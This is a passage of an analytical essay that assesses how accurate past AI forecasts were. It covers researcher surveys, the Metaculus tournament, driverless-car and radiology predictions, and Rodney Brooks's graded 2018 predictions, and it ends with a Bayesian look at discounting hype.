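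Then researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes this shift but stresses how much the answers depend on framing. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is the obvious explanation, though Grace had also widened the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, which changed the mix of respondents somewhat. The gap between the answers to the two questions was still 69 years, which suggests that researchers had become more impressed by AI without forming a more coherent view of how it would develop.

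To turn such answers into one date, analysts also have to choose what kind of curve to fit to each person's three answers and how to combine thousands of curves, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Careful analysts could make different choices, and so publish different dates from the same data.

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon", and they do not appear to have been published since. There she defends her methods in detail, including the response rates, but sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She argues that they are worth collecting because governments have to bet on some view of AI's future, and a large number of fairly well-informed guesses is often better than the unstated guess of whoever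 makes the decision.

### The Metaculus tournament

Machine learning researchers know their field, but few of them practice forecasting, as users of the website Metaculus do. The site scores its users on thousands of questions and gives more weight to the forecasts of those who have been right before. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament there and offered prize money. Some of the tournament's 111 questions about AI progress were due to be settled within six months, and others after more than six years.

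Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 to test whether the crowd had expected faster or slower progress than occurred. Most questions asked for a number, such as the best score on a test by a certain date. The crowd gave a range of possible values with probabilities, and Prieto checked where the true value fell within it. If a crowd has no bias, the true values should be spread evenly, with as many in the top tenth of its forecasts as in the bottom tenth. If they cluster near the top, progress was faster than the crowd expected.

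Taken together, the 69 results showed no bias either way. But this hid two opposite errors:

| Kind of question | Example | What the crowd did |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a standard test of language or vision | Underestimated progress |
| Computing power | Performance of the top graphics chip per dollar | Overestimated progress |
| Research output | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Overestimated progress |
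| Economic indicators | Stock market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated, within the range of chance |

This resembles Kurzweil's record, in which predictions about AI's capabilities did better than those about its effects on daily life. Prieto considers that reading but has doubts about it. The computing questions included one on the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers in a six-month period can depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made much difference, so they provide little evidence of how the crowd would have judged the period that followed.

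The benchmark result is the most relevant to the hype discount because it concerns what AI systems could do. Practiced forecasters with money at stake predicted too little progress on benchmarks, so lowering their forecasts would have increased the error. Lowering the forecasts for computing power and paper counts would have made them more accurate, so, as in Grace's survey, forecasters needed to know which kind of claim to doubt.

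The crowd's accuracy was unimpressive. On Metaculus's scoring scale, a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored zero or below. Forecasts were no less accurate for questions due in about two years than for those due within one, and questions with more forecasters were not predicted more accurately. When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to miss by a lot. In those cases, the true value fell in the bottom tenth of the crowd's predicted range more often than between there and the middle.

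Other analyses of Metaculus broadly agree. One from 2021 covered 64 AI questions and found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Metaculus later examined 152 AI questions and found that its forecasts were clearly better than chance but worse than its forecasts on other subjects. Prieto also looked at a smaller set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020, which a mix of AI safety experts and top Metaculus forecasters had answered. This group averaged 1.77 on the numerical questions, far better than the tournament crowd, and again showed no bias. Only 11 such questions had resolved, however, and the difference could come from easier questions.

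None of these tests covers human-level AI, and the Metaculus crowd's forecasts of it were much less steady than those of Grace's researchers. Alexander followed a question about when an AI would be able to pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences, learn a video game and pass a Turing test. The crowd's predicted date began at 2055 and dropped to 2033 after GPT-3. It then moved about 15 years later, for no reason Alexander could find, before falling again in April 2022. That month Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model much like GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. PaLM improved on GPT-3 roughly as earlier research had predicted.

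Some forecasters said that PaLM had removed their doubts about whether scaling would continue. That was a reasonable conclusion, but it doesn't explain why the crowd had earlier moved its date back toward the 2040s, when no comparable evidence against scaling had appeared. Practiced forecasters have continued to be too cautious since then. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated the progress of the previous 18 months by more than AI experts did.

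## Driverless cars and radiologists

The Metaculus crowd expected too little progress on standard tests of AI, but the best-known forecasts about driverless cars and radiology were too optimistic. In the 2010s car companies promised fleets of driverless taxis by about 2020, and Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. People who distrust claims about AI have cited both failures since. But in both fields AI learned to do things that careful skeptics had considered very hard.

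### A left turn across traffic

In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Levy and Murnane (2004) tried to work out which jobs computers would take over. They reasoned that because computers follow rules, they do well at tasks that people can reduce to rules, such as arithmetic. Their example of a task that is hard to reduce to rules was driving in traffic. A truck driver takes in a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations, and Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic.

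This was a sensible view at the time. In March 2004 the American military's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of desert with no traffic, and the best entry traveled less than eight miles. But the next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 a robotic SUV from Carnegie Mellon won a race on mock city streets among other moving cars.

Google then hired leading members of the winning teams, including Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon and Sebastian Thrun from Stanford. In October 2010, six years after the economists' book, the company announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google is testing self-driving cars* (2010), the routes included Hollywood Boulevard and San Francisco's steep, winding Lombard Street.

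The economist Daniel Susskind uses driving as an example of how his profession has often underestimated machines. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down everything a driver knows, as Cyc's builders had found with common sense. But they wrongly assumed that a machine would need written rules to drive. Google gave its cars laser scanners and detailed maps, which human drivers do without, and engineers later used deep learning to recognize pedestrians and other vehicles from examples.

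The 2010 demonstration was still a long way from a taxi service. Carnegie Mellon University (2010) reported that the cars had driven just over 1,000 miles with no human intervention, and the 140,000 miles included occasional help. Even 140,000 perfect miles would have said little about deadly crashes, because they are so rare. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe:

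ln(20) / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

This is nearly 2,000 times as far as Google's cars had gone. People on the project seem to have understood that much work remained. Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) attributes to Thrun an estimate that deployment was more than eight years away. The estimate was accurate. Google's project, renamed Waymo, began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018 with an employee at the wheel, and offered the public rides with nobody at the wheel in October 2020.

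### The promises of the 2010s

Most of the dated promises that followed were much bolder.

| Who | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His team would try to make sure his 11-year-old son didn't need a driver's license in four and a half years | By then Waymo served only part of the Phoenix area |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such trip in time |
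| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels would carry paying riders in 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis would operate in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | It would add up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, enough for about a million trips a day | It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and made over half a million trips a week |
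| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

These people knew the technology well, but they were also competing for investors, customers and engineers. Musk based his 2019 figure for deployment on a forecast of what the software would be able to do. He expected Tesla to sell the cars first and make them driverless later with a software update, so the whole fleet would become taxis almost as soon as the software was good enough.

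Urmson became more careful within a year. In March 2016 he told an audience in Austin that the wait might be three years or thirty, depending on the place, and that the cars would probably come first to places with good weather and easy roads. Waymo did start in the sunny suburbs of Phoenix. (The roboticist Rodney Brooks published much more cautious dates in 2018 and has graded them every year since.)

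### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo is now a real business, though a small one compared with those promises. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 less than a year later. The company operates in 15 American cities. KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* says Waymo hopes to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, the number it had once expected to add several years earlier.

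The company still makes optimistic promises. Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and its co-chief executive repeated the target in February, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In mid-November the company still reported more than half a million trips a week, so it will almost certainly miss the target.

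*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports more detailed figures from California's regulator. There were 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year before. The cars drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter, 47.9% of them without a rider. Californians drive roughly 80 billion miles in a quarter, so Waymo accounts for about 0.04% of the total.

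Waymo also appears to be losing a lot of money. It belongs to a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Some of that loss comes from the division's other businesses.

Skeptics who thought computers could not cope with city traffic had been proved wrong by 2020 at the latest, but enthusiasts who expected computers to replace human drivers by then were much further off. People still do nearly all the driving in 2026.

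### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that radiologists were like the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. People who quote him often leave out the ten-year possibility.

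The time Hinton allowed for his 2016 forecast runs out at the end of 2026, and hospitals cannot find enough radiologists. In the Works in Progress article *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2025), Deena Mousa reports that American training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025. At the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI widely, the number of radiologists has risen by 55% since 2016 to more than 400, according to Steve Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) in The New York Times. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

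That describes the forecast fairly, but not the advice to stop training radiologists. An American doctor needs at least five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist, so a shortage would take years to fix. If programs had stopped admitting people in 2017, the country would now be missing five classes of about 1,000, or roughly 13% of the approximately 37,500 radiologists it had in 2023. Even someone who thought Hinton was probably right about the images had good reason to reject the advice, because training too many radiologists for a few years would have done much less harm than training too few.

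The forecast about AI's capability was more accurate. In 2017 a Stanford team presented CheXNet, a network that beat the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in a set of chest X-rays. It is harder to say whether AI now outperforms radiologists at everything they read, because most studies test one kind of image and one or a few diseases.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence about AI in actual screening comes from a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results. Half the women got the usual Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read most of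 these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

The radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had shown that they also had 44% less reading to do.

The percentages need some care. The researchers could not know about every cancer, so they counted those found at screening and those that doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due:

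With AI: 338 / (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

Without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%

Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If the number diagnosed later had stayed at 93, the AI group would still have reached 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding those does not help the woman. A fall in the number diagnosed later is better evidence of a benefit, but the 12% fall was not statistically significant.

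Even so, the trial is strong evidence that AI can do much of the reading without making screening worse. Hinton expected AI to compete with radiologists. In the trial, it mostly did the work of the second radiologist, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether AI could replace radiologists entirely.

### Why ability did not become replacement

Rare cases are the first obstacle. An AI system can do well on average and still fail in situations that rarely appear in its training data. At half a million trips a week, a problem that occurs on one trip in 100,000 comes up about five times a week. Road construction has been a persistent problem for Waymo. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed work zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Similar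 incidents had happened in May, and Waymo had recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles to fix the problem.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from some hospitals and found that they usually did worse on X-rays from others. The networks had also learned to identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, which helped them predict pneumonia because it was much more common in one system than in another. A hospital that bought such a network could have found it much less accurate than the published results.

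A company that replaces a driver or a radiologist also has to take on the liability that person would usually carry. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and GM gave up on the service 14 months later. In radiology, the doctor who signs the report is responsible for it, and few software companies have offered to accept that liability for every scan.

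Regulators also cause delays. Waymo can sometimes begin paid rides within months of mapping a city, but it takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis. Regulators can also restrict a service after it has started. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways on November 11, and that the company then paused freeway rides everywhere. Waymo can resume them in California once it shows that its cars respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In radiology, American federal rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, however good the software is.

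The fourth obstacle is that jobs contain more than the task AI has learned. A study of radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervise scans, carry out procedures, teach, and discuss results with other doctors. If AI halved the time they spent on images, it would save 18% of their working day:

0.5 × 36% = 18%

Running driverless taxis also involves extra work. Waymo needs people to clean, charge and repair its cars, and in California remote staff helped a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides.

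Rising demand can then absorb the time saved. In the radiology example, each scan takes 82% as much work as before, so a 22% increase in scans would bring total work back to its original level, if the other duties grew in proportion. Older patients need more scans, and doctors order more as scanning becomes quicker and easier. Demand for radiologists can therefore rise as they become more productive, at least while each case still requires a person.

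None of these obstacles is permanent. In 2018 American regulators authorized software that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor interpreting the result, and its developer accepted liability for the software's errors. This was a good place to start because the software only has to look for signs of one common disease and refer patients who have them to a specialist.

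### What a discount would have done in 2016

A forecaster who applied the hype discount in 2016 would have given very good advice about jobs. Medical students could safely have chosen radiology, and cities could safely have kept planning for human drivers. But a mild discount would not have been enough. Ford promised driverless cars in five years. Multiplying that wait by 1.5 gives early 2024, and doubling it gives 2026, but Ford still has no driverless taxi service.

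Applying the same discount to forecasts of what the machines could do would have meant underestimating them. Someone who doubted in 2016 that a car could drive itself through San Francisco, or that software could safely take over much of the reading in breast screening, would have been proved wrong within a decade. Thrun's reported estimate from 2010 was nearly right, and doubling the wait he predicted would have put the first service in 2026, when Waymo was already in 15 cities.

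Disappointment about deployment can also lead people to give up on a technology too early. Waymo went from about 50,000 paid driverless rides a week in May 2024 to about 500,000 less than two years later. Argo AI had closed in 2022 and GM abandoned Cruise in 2024, which made it easy to conclude that driverless taxis had failed.

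## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions of 2018

Few skeptics knew as much about driverless cars and robots as Rodney Brooks. He ran MIT's AI laboratory, built Cog, the humanoid robot that Kassan later listed among AI's failures, and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum. He had once been an enthusiast. In 2008, his *Hope on the horizon* described the robots then used by the army and for cleaning American homes as the lead-up to "a classic hockey-stick growth curve". By 2018 he thought the hype was excessive, and on January 1 he published a list of dated predictions, which he promised to grade every January until 2050.

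### Seven mistakes

In an essay four months earlier, Brooks (2017) had described seven mistakes that people make when they predict the future of AI. Three are about what machines can do. One is to overrate a program by judging it as they would judge a person. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park probably also knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether you can eat one, but image-labeling programs in 2017 could produce the caption without being able to answer either question. Another is to be misled by words like "learn" and "understand", which cover many abilities in a person but only a narrow one in a program. The third is to treat a technology they can't explain as magic, with no limits.

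A fourth mistake is to expect exponential growth to continue. The memory of a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given:

160 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 160,000 gigabytes

The best iPhone of 2017 had 256 gigabytes of storage, because most people didn't need more once it could hold all their music. Brooks thought deep learning's success was "an isolated event" that had taken thirty years, and that no law determined when the next one would come.

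The other three are about time. People overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. They imagine one invention arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, as in films. They also expect hardware to spread as fast as software. A website can change its code every hour at almost no cost, but cars stay on the road for decades, and Brooks still saw factory computers running a version of Windows from 1990. A German van drove itself 20 kilometers along a public freeway in 1987, and he thought real deployment of driverless cars might take four to six decades from then, or until between 2027 and 2047.

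### Three kinds of date

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) used three forms of prediction. "No earlier than 2032" means something will not happen before 2032, and "By 2020" means it will happen by then. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050, which begins just after his 95th birthday. Some entries have both an earliest and a latest date.

Brooks based his dates on how far each technology had already come. He put a technology a long way off if nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, and somewhat closer if a prototype existed. If it was already in wide use and needed only gradual improvement, he thought it might come fairly soon. For driverless cars, he added that his milestones were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses".

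The three tables have 43 entries, on cars, on robotics and AI, and on space travel. Here are six of them:

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's grade | What an independent grader could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The popular press starts reporting that the deep learning era is over | By 2020 | Accurate | Doubtful |
| A new "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Accurate | Right about the date, but the new thing was deep learning |
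| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic | About right |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | Too pessimistic about the technology |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | First date accurate | Agrees |
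| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Still open | Still open, and hard to test |

Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, counted the first of these as correct because The Economist had run an article about AI's limitations and people's disappointment with it. Such an article does not say that an era is over. The prediction was also about journalists, not the technology. When Yann LeCun objected in 2018 that deep learning was not going away, Brooks agreed and said he expected the hype to burst and move on to something else. The hype moved on to language models, which are also deep learning. A student who avoided deep learning because of the prediction would have made a serious mistake.

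Brooks also predicted that the next big thing would be something people were already working on and had published papers about. This was a good guess, since Google's researchers had published the design behind GPT-3 in June 2017. But he didn't recognize it in his 2021 scorecard, where he called GPT-3 a "mirage", said its rants would keep it out of any serious product, and saw no real candidates for the next big thing. ChatGPT, which used an improved version of GPT-3, came out less than two years later. Even in January 2023, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023), he wrote that large language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off.

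Brooks judged his prediction about a conversational agent more harshly than he needed to. He now wants an agent that keeps updating its understanding of the world, but he originally asked only for long-term context and varied conversation. By 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, so I would give him credit for this prediction.

His predictions about robots have been the most accurate. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks reported that no laboratory had shown a home robot that could cope with clutter and even a single step. He had also predicted that before 2028 nobody would deploy a robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, or one that carries a package from a van to inside the front door. He is very likely right about both.

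Brooks's prediction about a doglike robot is harder to judge. A commenter objected in 2018 that the words "seems as" would let developers take shortcuts, and thought people might have a pet-like experience with a robot within five years. No robot has come close to replacing a dog, but the objection is fair because Brooks never said whom the robot would have to convince.

### Does a Waymo ride count?

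By the end of 2024, anyone in San Francisco could order a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. Brooks (2025) acknowledged that this "looks and feels like" the service he had ruled out until 2032. But he created a new grade, "hemming and hawing", rather than mark himself as too pessimistic. The grade is for cases where something seems to have happened early but isn't what its promoters had promised. His reason was that Waymo has remote staff who don't steer the cars but do give them advice, such as to change lanes and go around a parked truck.

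The 2018 post has no rule about remote staff. Brooks first mentioned them in a January 2019 comment, where he wrote that driverless meant "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". That was before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, so he didn't invent the rule to rescue a failed prediction. But he stretched the rule when he applied it to Waymo, because its remote staff give the cars occasional advice and don't operate them.

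Waymo's cars depend on human staff. On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some of them sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests came in faster than people could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. This makes it hard to accept the claim on Waymo's website, quoted by ArcaMax, that its technology is "always in control from pickup to destination".

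It's less clear how often the staff help. Brooks cited reports that they give advice every one or two miles. The California figure, about four stopped cars helped per 100 rides, suggests they help much less often, but it may leave out advice to cars that are still moving.

Brooks has two better arguments. First, the prediction requires pick-up and drop-off anywhere, and Waymo often chooses the spot itself. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, Brooks complained that a car had left him somewhere other than his house, even after he spent more than 20 minutes on a call with customer support. Second, he said at the start that only viable businesses would count, and Waymo still appears to be losing a lot of money. Under his 2018 rules, the prediction is therefore still open, but as a forecast of what a car would be able to do, it was about eight years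 too pessimistic.

(An easier entry covered driverless taxis with fixed stops and limited hours. The original date was no earlier than 2022, though recent scorecards print 2021. If Waymo's 2020 service near Phoenix counts, both dates were too late.)

The "hemming and hawing" category guards against companies stretching the meaning of a term. They now use "flying car" for an electric helicopter that can't drive on a road, and Brooks is right not to count one. But the category only excuses him for being too pessimistic. When things haven't happened in the way everyone said they would, Brooks (2026) writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions." He has no matching category for predictions that came true only on a loose reading, such as the one about the next big thing "beyond deep learning".

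### Forecasts that can't be too early

A prediction of "no earlier than 2032" is wrong only if the event happens before 2032, so it is correct even if the event never happens. Brooks could therefore give the same date whether he expected something in 2033 or not for another century, and that difference would matter to a city planning its streets.

Brooks has noticed this problem. In 2021 he said he might eventually use a pale blue for "no earlier than" predictions that he had marked correct but whose events still hadn't happened years later. In July 2026 he called his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, "wildly optimistic", but added that he could probably check them off as "not wrong".

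Of the 43 entries, 33 have no latest date, which makes his record on robots less impressive than it looks. Someone who had written "not in my lifetime" beside every robot on the list would also have made no mistakes so far. The record supports his general doubt about robots, but it can't yet show that he chose good dates.

His other ten entries fail if the event happens late, so they are a better test of his timing. By his own scorecards, six came true by their deadlines and three did not. Two of the misses were about spaceflight and the third was about the conversational agent. But three of the six successes were about what academics and journalists would say, and one of those, "academic rumblings" about deep learning's limits by 2017, had already come true when he published it.

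The one-sided predictions were still informative in 2018, because many knowledgeable people disagreed with them. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives and others made in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true. He also rejected the pandemic as an excuse for missed dates, arguing that forecasters are too optimistic because they don't allow for unexpected events such as the pandemic.

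Brooks's predictions would have been much more useful if he had given a latest date for each, and better still if he had given probabilities. For example, if he had given driverless taxis a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2035, readers could have seen how much an early arrival would surprise him, and a long delay would have counted against him.

### Brooks's verdict on himself

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". He found this ironic, since many readers in 2018 had thought he was very pessimistic. He also admitted that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models, and that he was lucky with the date he predicted for it.

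"Too optimistic" is a fair description of Brooks's predictions on several subjects. He said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, which some people called gloomy, but their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. The description isn't fair for driverless taxis, and it leaves out his largest error, which was in the text around the tables. There he wrote that progress in AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning separate systems for separate jobs. He also put the field less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence, though he admitted that he had made the number up. GPT-3, a single network that could do many tasks, appeared two years later.

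The tables have no entries on writing, programming or mathematics, where AI has since made its most surprising progress. Each year Brooks grades only the predictions in the tables, so even honest grading can miss this progress.

In July 2026 Brooks retired his long tables of predictions. He graded seven more entries before their dates arrived, which left 19 ungraded. Only two of those have a latest date: cities banning human drivers from some areas by 2031, and dexterous robot hands by 2040. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. This time he agreed to count services with remote staff. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and didn't see how it could reach 50 a year later. Waymo is already in 15, so he underestimated it again, but his prediction is still very likely to come true.

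He has also made five new predictions, which he posted on social media in March 2025 and repeated three weeks later on his blog, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. They cover the years 2026 to 2035:

- The successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly, and won't be general-purpose machines.
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in America, and profits will depend on how often people have to intervene.
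- Robot hands in actual use will remain "pathetic" next to human ones, and walking humanoids will be unsafe to stand near unless someone invents new mechanical systems.
- Researchers will find promising alternatives to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner.
- Good products based on language models will need to show which data led to an answer, and will need a lot of added machinery to keep the models under control.

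These predictions are a fairer test in one way, because all five come due at the same time and Brooks can't be excused for being late. But some are vague. He says robot hands may "improve markedly" and still be pathetic. On language models, he predicts what products will need but not what the models will be able to do, the subject he has misjudged most.

### Robots and software

Brooks's warning against judging a machine by one performance still applies to robots. Humanoids can dance and do somersaults, but they have practiced for that exact floor and may fail if there is a towel or a sheet of cardboard on it. The warning applies much less to software. Current models easily answer his Frisbee questions. In 2017 he also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first course. By January 2026 he was praising coding assistants, though he called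 programming a "narrow" use. The general-purpose models that write code also write essays and prove theorems, so one impressive performance is now better evidence of what else a system can do than it was in 2017.

Brooks's point about exponential growth has also held up only in part. Computer chips improved for decades because engineers could keep shrinking the electrical charges that stand for a 1 or a 0. A motor that has to lift a heavy load can't shrink like that. Brooks thinks engineers might halve its size once by removing waste, but not twice. Language models, however, improved fairly regularly for years because of larger networks and more data. As Brooks said, no law guarantees that this will continue, but anyone who treated deep learning as an isolated event missed a useful trend.

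Brooks was most clearly right about the slow spread of hardware. In 2025 he added the rule of thumb that a robot needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each further nine. By that rule, a capable home robot demonstrated in 2027 would not reach 99.9% until about 2037, which suggests that his own date of 2030 for an expensive product was too early. Software can spread faster because it doesn't need factories, and hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT within three years of its release. Companies are slower to change how they work, and Brooks wrote in an August 2026 essay that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely. His example is Linux, an operating system that dates from 1991 and that Microsoft adopted only in 2012.

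Brooks has also relied on the hype discount alone. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* quoted his warning that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". Nearly three years later, it hasn't come. In a comment on the August 2026 essay, a reader asked whether technologies might now be spreading faster, perhaps taking ten years where the car took fifty. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that everyone in his examples had made it. He had given specific reasons why robots would take a long time, such as motors, falls and cluttered homes, but he gave the reader none for language models.

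## Did discounting past hype help or hurt?

Brooks called it a mistake to think that this time is different. That claim was wrong for language models but mostly right for robots. The other sets of forecasts show much the same split.

| Forecasts | Kind of claim | Direction of error | Hype discount used? | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil in 1999 | Capability and deployment, with dates | Far too early on most subjects, close on the Turing test | By his critics | Yes on medicine, gadgets and daily life, no on AI |
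| Kassan and Shermer | Capability of AI as a whole | Far too late | Yes, heavily | Yes on Cyc and Cog, no on the field |
| The alarmed forecasters | Arrival of human-level AI | Yudkowsky too early in 2001, Cotra probably too late, Legg close so far | By some of their critics | Yes on Yudkowsky's own projects, no on AI as a whole |
| Marcus | Lasting flaws of deep learning | Too pessimistic about capability, right about reliability | Sometimes, alongside experiments | No on capability |
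| Hofstadter and Mitchell | Capability in language | Too late | By Mitchell | Yes on the deadlines she attacked, no on how progress would come |
| Researchers and forecasting crowds | Capability, mostly with dates | Far too late on mathematics, too early on robots | No, but Levermore tested one | No, it made the scores worse |
| Driverless cars and radiology | Mostly deployment, with dates | Years too early | By doubters | Yes, though a mild discount was not enough |
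| Brooks | Both, with dates | Slightly early on robots, too late on language models | Yes, with engineering reasons | Yes on robots, no on language models |

Discounting past hype worked best on claims about products, jobs and machines that move, and worst on claims about what software could do with language, code and mathematics.

It's hard to tell how much discounting past hype helped or hurt these forecasts, because most of these people had other reasons too. Brooks knew about motors and cluttered homes. Kassan understood why typing in common sense by hand would fail. When those reasons were good, the forecasts were usually good, and they did badly when they had little to go on besides the record of broken promises. But eight rows are too few to show whether that record is a good reason on its own, so inferring from it needs a separate test.

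### Promises that carry no information

The hype discount starts from the same observation as Taylor's essay, that people promise AI whether or not it is near. Musk is an extreme example. According to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, he had predicted every year for about seven years that Teslas would drive themselves within a year or so. His latest prediction was therefore no evidence that it would happen this time.

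Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make to a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds (a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4):

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if success is near / chance of the claim if success is far off)

Suppose a listener starts by giving some achievement a 20% chance within twenty years, and then a promoter announces that it is close. The numbers here are invented:

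| Chance of such a claim if success is near | Chance of such a claim if success is far off | The listener's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 60% | 90% | 14% |

If promoters make the claim equally often whether or not it is true, the listener should stay at 20%. A listener who had believed the promoter and gone up to 60% should come back down to 20%. Discounting hype is sound to that extent, but worthless promises are no reason to go below 20%. Shermer went from distrusting the prophets to "centuries away", and he needed another argument to justify that estimate.

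A promise of success is evidence against success only if promoters make such promises more often when success is far off than when it is near. A company with a failing project may promise more to keep its investors, and a laboratory close to a breakthrough may keep quiet. But none of the skeptics showed that AI researchers in general behave this way.

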